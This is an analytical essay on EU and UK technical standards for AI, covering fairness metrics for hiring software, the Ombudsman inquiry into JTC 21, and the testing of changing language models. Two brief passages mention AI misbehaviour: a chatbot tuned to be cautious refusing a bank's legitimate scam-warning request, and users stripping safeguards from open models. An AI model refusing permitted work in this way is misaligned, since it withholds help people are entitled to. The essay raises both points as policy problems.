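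In the EU, the Commission is the main judge of whether a standard is good enough, and it makes that judgment when deciding whether to cite the standard. This helps national authorities that lack AI expertise, because they don't each have to assess the same document. But one bad decision affects all 27 member states, so Ostmann's condition that someone must be able to tell a good standard from a poor one matters even more in the EU than in Britain.

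Ostmann's point that standards can fill gaps where no regulation exists is relevant mainly to the many AI systems outside the high-risk category, because the EU wrote the law for high-risk systems before the standards. A company that follows a standard for a system outside that category gets no presumption of conformity under the high-risk rules, much as in Britain.

The Act also applies to British companies that sell high-risk systems in the EU. BSI publishes the quality management standard in Britain as BS EN 18286, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) presents it as useful for reaching EU markets. BSI was advertising the presumption of conformity in July, three months before the citation that could create it. A firm that sells hiring software in Leeds and Paris could use the same procedures in both cities, but following a cited standard could shift the burden of proof only in Paris.

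## What standards cannot settle about values and safety

A company that sells hiring software can follow a standard carefully and still not know whether its software is fair. Ostmann touched on this kind of problem at the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, when Lord Young asked him what he meant by the ethical implications of new technologies. He answered that people had long debated "how to distinguish between safety issues and ethical issues", but didn't take a side. He said the Turing treated ethical AI as a very broad category, covering how people design and use a system and how it affects employment or democracy.

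He added that a system can work reliably when people use it as intended and still be open to misuse. His example was fraud committed with a language model. A reliability test wouldn't detect this problem, because the model may write a scam email as competently as an honest one.

Later he pointed out that regulators usually oversee organisations, while anyone can use ChatGPT at home and many open models are free to download. He thought this limited what regulators could do, and that malicious use might call for other kinds of law. Standards have much the same limit, since a fraudster has none of the reasons a bank has to follow ISO/IEC 42001. Even if the developer of an open model builds in safeguards that meet a standard, a user who downloads the model may be able to remove them.

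Ostmann also agreed with the other witnesses about "the importance of open and inclusive processes" for policy-making and the coming AI safety summit. He had said something similar about standards committees at the workshop five days earlier. In his evidence to the Lords, he didn't address whether an inclusive committee can settle a dispute about values or can only make sure that everyone is heard.

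### A fairness test for hiring software

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and the software selects 300 of the men and 200 of the women for interview. The ratio of the women's selection rate (20%) to the men's (30%) is 0.67. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute mentions this rule as evidence that people can standardise at least some ethical questions.

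A standards committee could usefully settle how to measure the ratio, including whether to count all applicants or only those who passed a first check, how many months of data to include, and how many applicants are too few. With only ten men and ten women, for example, selecting three men and two women also gives 0.67, but selecting one more woman would bring the ratio to 1.

The committee has no technical way to show that 0.8 is the right minimum. A minimum of 0.9 would catch more discrimination, but it would also flag more employers whose figures have an innocent explanation. The employer in the example could reach 0.8 by interviewing 40 more women, but it could also do so by turning away 50 more men, which wouldn't help any women.

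It is also debatable whether selection rates are the right thing to compare. Suppose that 400 of the men and 200 of the women are qualified, and that the software selects 60% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups. This produces the same 300 men and 200 women, but the software now looks quite different depending on the measure:

| Measure | Men | Women | What it suggests |
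|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants selected | 30% | 20% | The software disadvantages women |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 60% | 60% | The software treats qualified people equally |
| Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 80% | 60% | Selection is a less reliable sign of ability for women |

Better engineering can't remove the conflict, because the third figure equals the second multiplied by the share of applicants who are qualified, divided by the first. For men that is 60% × 40% ÷ 30%, or 80%. As long as the qualified share differs between men and women, no software that selects any qualified people can make all three rows equal. Someone also has to decide who counts as qualified, and if the employer relies on old performance reviews, any bias in those reviews will affect the second and third rows.

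Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a program used in the United States to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Critics said it penalised African Americans by one measure of fairness, but it was fair by another.

The right answer may also depend on the country. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards. One said that a standard following the four-fifths rule would be illegal to deploy in the UK. That claim seems too strong for a standard that only explains how to calculate the ratio. But British equality law sets no threshold of 0.8. A gap smaller than the rule allows can still be unlawful if the employer can't justify it, and choosing less qualified women over men to reach 0.8 could also be unlawful.

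### Who should choose

Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards bodies shouldn't make these choices. EU law has long relied on harmonised standards for product safety, but before the AI Act it had never used them to show that a product respects fundamental rights. A committee can reasonably decide how much heat a fire door must withstand, but setting a minimum ratio for hiring would mean deciding how much discrimination is acceptable. Gornet and Maxwell would leave that decision to regulators and judges, who can look at the particular case. The standards committees are private, draw many of their members from industry, and have mostly technical expertise.

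They also worry that companies would pick whichever measure makes them look best. The vendor in the example would advertise that it selects 60% of qualified men and 60% of qualified women, and customers would give that claim more weight if the measure appeared in an official standard. The CE mark could add to the problem. Manufacturers put it on a product to declare that it complies with EU law, but people often take it as a guarantee of quality, even though defective breast implants have carried it.

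The Ada Lovelace Institute doubts that the European Commission can make the political choices and leave only technical detail to the standards bodies, as defenders of the arrangement usually claim. The Commission's request for standards uses terms such as the "representativeness" of a dataset, which could be a mathematical property, a legal question or a moral one. Data for hiring software might represent the people who usually apply, everyone able to do the job, or the whole population. An engineer who picks one of these makes a decision about fairness, perhaps without noticing.

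The European Parliament and the member states have some control over harmonised standards at the end of the process. Gornet and Maxwell complain that neither can veto a standard. The European Commission points out that both can formally object once it has cited the standard. But the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so an objection is much weaker than a veto.

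### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman about how the Commission oversees AI standards. It wanted the public to see the meeting minutes of JTC 21, the European committee that drafts the standards, and to know who employs the committee's experts. It also wanted consultants to name their clients.

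The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had no record of the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each person. In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice had found an overriding public interest in releasing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling doesn't apply to drafts and minutes, which have no legal effect. It also argued that it must refuse access to them to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests.

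The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wasn't satisfied. In her letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the Court hadn't ruled either way on documents from the drafting stage, and asked for a meeting to explore whether the Commission could legally require more openness.

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration by the Commission in her decision of 25 November. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. She publicised this request two days later.

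The finding concerns the Commission's conduct, so it doesn't answer Gornet and Maxwell's objection that private committees shouldn't decide questions about rights. More openness would still help outsiders judge whether a committee had a good reason for choosing a particular measure of fairness. To do that, they need to know who argued for the measure and who pays those people. They can't see this now, although anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry and a cited standard is open to disclosure.

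### More people on the committees

Ostmann proposed to remedy unequal participation by bringing in more of the people who were missing, and the EU already pays for some of this. The Commission puts its average yearly support at €1.37 million for the consumer organisation ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation, for work on standards of every kind. Outsiders also have some influence, since Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the JTC 21 working group on risk management and quality management.

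The Commission also cites a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is some evidence against the view that industry runs the committee. But the Commission doesn't say how many people answered, and an "independent" expert may have industry clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to name them.

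Participants also differ greatly in how much time they can give, which a head count does not measure. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some interviewees said that large companies place experts on several national committees. Each country has one vote at ISO, so a company that does this can influence more than one vote.

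Several interviewees said wider participation had slowed the work down, a drawback its supporters don't always mention, because new members reopened questions on which the committee had nearly agreed. The AI Standards Hub and NIST, the American standards institute, have tried a lighter approach, collecting comments on drafts from a wider public and passing them to the committees. Some civil society groups doubted that anything short of full membership would give them real influence.

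Even so, wider participation is useful. A trade union may know that a screening tool rejects people with gaps in their careers, which an engineer might not think to test. But the union and the employers could understand the tool equally well and still disagree about whether the minimum ratio should be 0.8 or 0.9. Nobody elected either of them to decide for everyone else, and they may find it easiest to agree on a text without a number.

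### Leaving the threshold to the law

Gornet and Maxwell would welcome a standard that sets no numerical threshold. They think standards can define the available measures, establish a common vocabulary, and set out how to assess risks and who in a company should be responsible. In their view, a standard shouldn't prescribe which definition of fairness applies to a given use, what level of unfairness is tolerable, or how much accuracy to give up for fairness. In the hiring example, the vendor would have to report all three rows of the table, and a regulator or judge would decide whether the results were acceptable. Gornet and Maxwell take this emphasis on disclosure partly from the legal scholars Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt.

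This seems the best use of standards for fairness, but it fits awkwardly with the AI Act. Companies want to know what is enough to comply, and under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should leave "no room for arbitrary choices" and include tests that show compliance objectively. If a standard lists three measures and lets the vendor set its own limits, the vendor still makes an important choice. Gornet and Maxwell recognise the problem and doubt that harmonised standards on fundamental rights are desirable at all.

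The Commission could make the choice itself, because the Act also allows it to write common specifications where harmonised standards don't adequately address fundamental rights. This would at least leave the decision to a public institution. But in February 2026 the Commission wasn't planning any, and said it would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate.

The Ada Lovelace Institute responds that standards never have to be sufficient on their own. Medical standards also involve difficult value judgements, and they work because other institutions support them. A doctor who followed a standard can still lose a malpractice case, in which expert witnesses help the court decide what was reasonable. Regulators also assess new drugs before doctors can prescribe them.

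Courts could do the same for hiring software, since a presumption of conformity with the AI Act doesn't settle whether an employer has broken discrimination law. But a rejected applicant usually sees only her own rejection. She would need the figures for all 2,000 applicants to see the pattern, and by the time a court ruled, the software might have rejected thousands more people. The check before sale is also weaker than in medicine, because most providers of hiring software assess it themselves. The comparison with medicine therefore supports stronger regulators and compulsory disclosure more than it supports relying on standards as they are.

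### Testing models that keep changing

Nearly everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't help people commit fraud, so safety might seem easier to standardise than fairness. Safety standards for ordinary products can be very precise. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites the American standard for children's car seats, which runs to more than 18,000 words and specifies the water temperature for washing the test dummies' clothes. Engineers can write rules in such detail because they understand crashes well and a seat doesn't change after it leaves the factory.

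Language models lack both advantages. The Alan Turing Institute told the Lords in written evidence that the risks of more capable AI were very hard to determine with the tools available in 2023. In the same submission, it called for standards specific to language models, which would need the tests it said were missing. The submission combined the views of many Turing researchers, so it doesn't show what Ostmann himself thought.

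Testing is still a problem three years later. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) explain in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that a standard needs a method that independent laboratories can repeat with consistent results. A model can give different answers to the same question, even with apparently identical settings. Engineers can suppress much of this variation in a laboratory, but the test then no longer resembles normal use. Many benchmarks also reward models for using superficial patterns, and a small change in the questions can sharply lower the score.

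Bisconti and Galisai suggest accepting the variation and measuring it. A laboratory would first test the model under fixed conditions, then vary those conditions in controlled ways and report how much the results change. Suppose two laboratories each send a chatbot 1,000 requests for help with fraud, and one gets 12 harmful answers while the other gets 19. A good standard would treat these results as consistent because chance could easily explain the difference, but a result of 90 would need an explanation.

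That solves part of the measurement problem, but the committee would still have to decide how many harmful answers are too many. A developer can usually reduce the number by making the chatbot more cautious, but the chatbot may then refuse to help a bank's staff write a warning about scams. The developer has to weigh the harm from each kind of error, much as an employer does with hiring software. The distinction Ostmann described between safety and ethics is unclear here too.

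Updates also pose a difficulty, because repeating every test after each one could be too expensive. Bisconti and Galisai propose monitoring some properties continuously, testing others at regular intervals, and fully reassessing the model when a change affects its purpose, risks or performance. This is sensible, but it relies on the developer to recognise which changes matter.

Roberts and Ziosi found that an ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to write. A three-year project begun when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 would have finished in late 2025, after developers had replaced the original model several times. Roberts and Ziosi consider even ISO's faster procedures too slow for AI, and warn that their lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get the text they want.

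Many existing bias standards also assume a simpler kind of system than a language model, as Roberts and Ziosi point out. The hiring software in the example sorts people into two groups, so it is at least possible to count who ends up in each. A language model produces text, and its developer has to consider whether it stereotypes people across many subjects and languages.

They conclude that formal standards bodies should concentrate on well-established problems and general processes. The detailed tests would come from faster organisations, such as MLCommons (an engineering consortium that produces benchmarks) and the government institutes that evaluate advanced models. The formal standard might require a developer to test for misuse, and it might refer to a separate benchmark that its maintainers can update every few months.

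This division of labour handles speed well, but legitimacy less well. A business consortium may well be less open than ISO. Roberts and Ziosi themselves note that companies have weak incentives to write strict rules about harm to other people unless someone pressures them. Government institutes are publicly accountable, but their links with the standards committees appeared weak. According to the interviewees, some leading developers, including OpenAI, were also largely absent from the formal committees.

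### Different thresholds for different sectors

Bisconti and Galisai propose a different division, between general standards and sector profiles. The general standards would require every provider to assess risks, keep records and use certain families of tests. Each profile would set thresholds for a particular use. For software that helps doctors decide which patients to treat first, the profile might set the minimum share of urgent cases the software must catch and require its confidence estimates to be equally reliable across demographic groups. A profile for railways could use the same tests with different thresholds.

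The advantage is that people who know the work would choose the numbers. A rate of missed cases that is tolerable in moderating online comments could be disastrous in diagnosing cancer, so a general committee can't set one figure for both. This approach is also close to Ostmann's argument for relying on existing regulators. Where nobody yet knows a safe threshold, Bisconti and Galisai suggest that the provider release the system gradually and watch for early signs of harm.

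However, the proposal conflicts with Gornet and Maxwell's on fairness. A hiring profile would have to contain a limit such as 0.8, and a committee of recruitment specialists has no more authority than one of engineers to decide how much discrimination is acceptable. The profile would be easier to defend if a public authority set that limit and the committee wrote only the method for checking it. Thresholds in the standard itself are less objectionable for medical accuracy or railway safety, where sectors have established ways of setting limits.

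Sector profiles also work only for systems that belong to a sector. A bank's chatbot could have a banking profile, but the model behind it also writes poetry and answers medical questions, and a fraudster may be running a copy at home. No sector's specialists are responsible for deciding how often the model may help with fraud in that setting.
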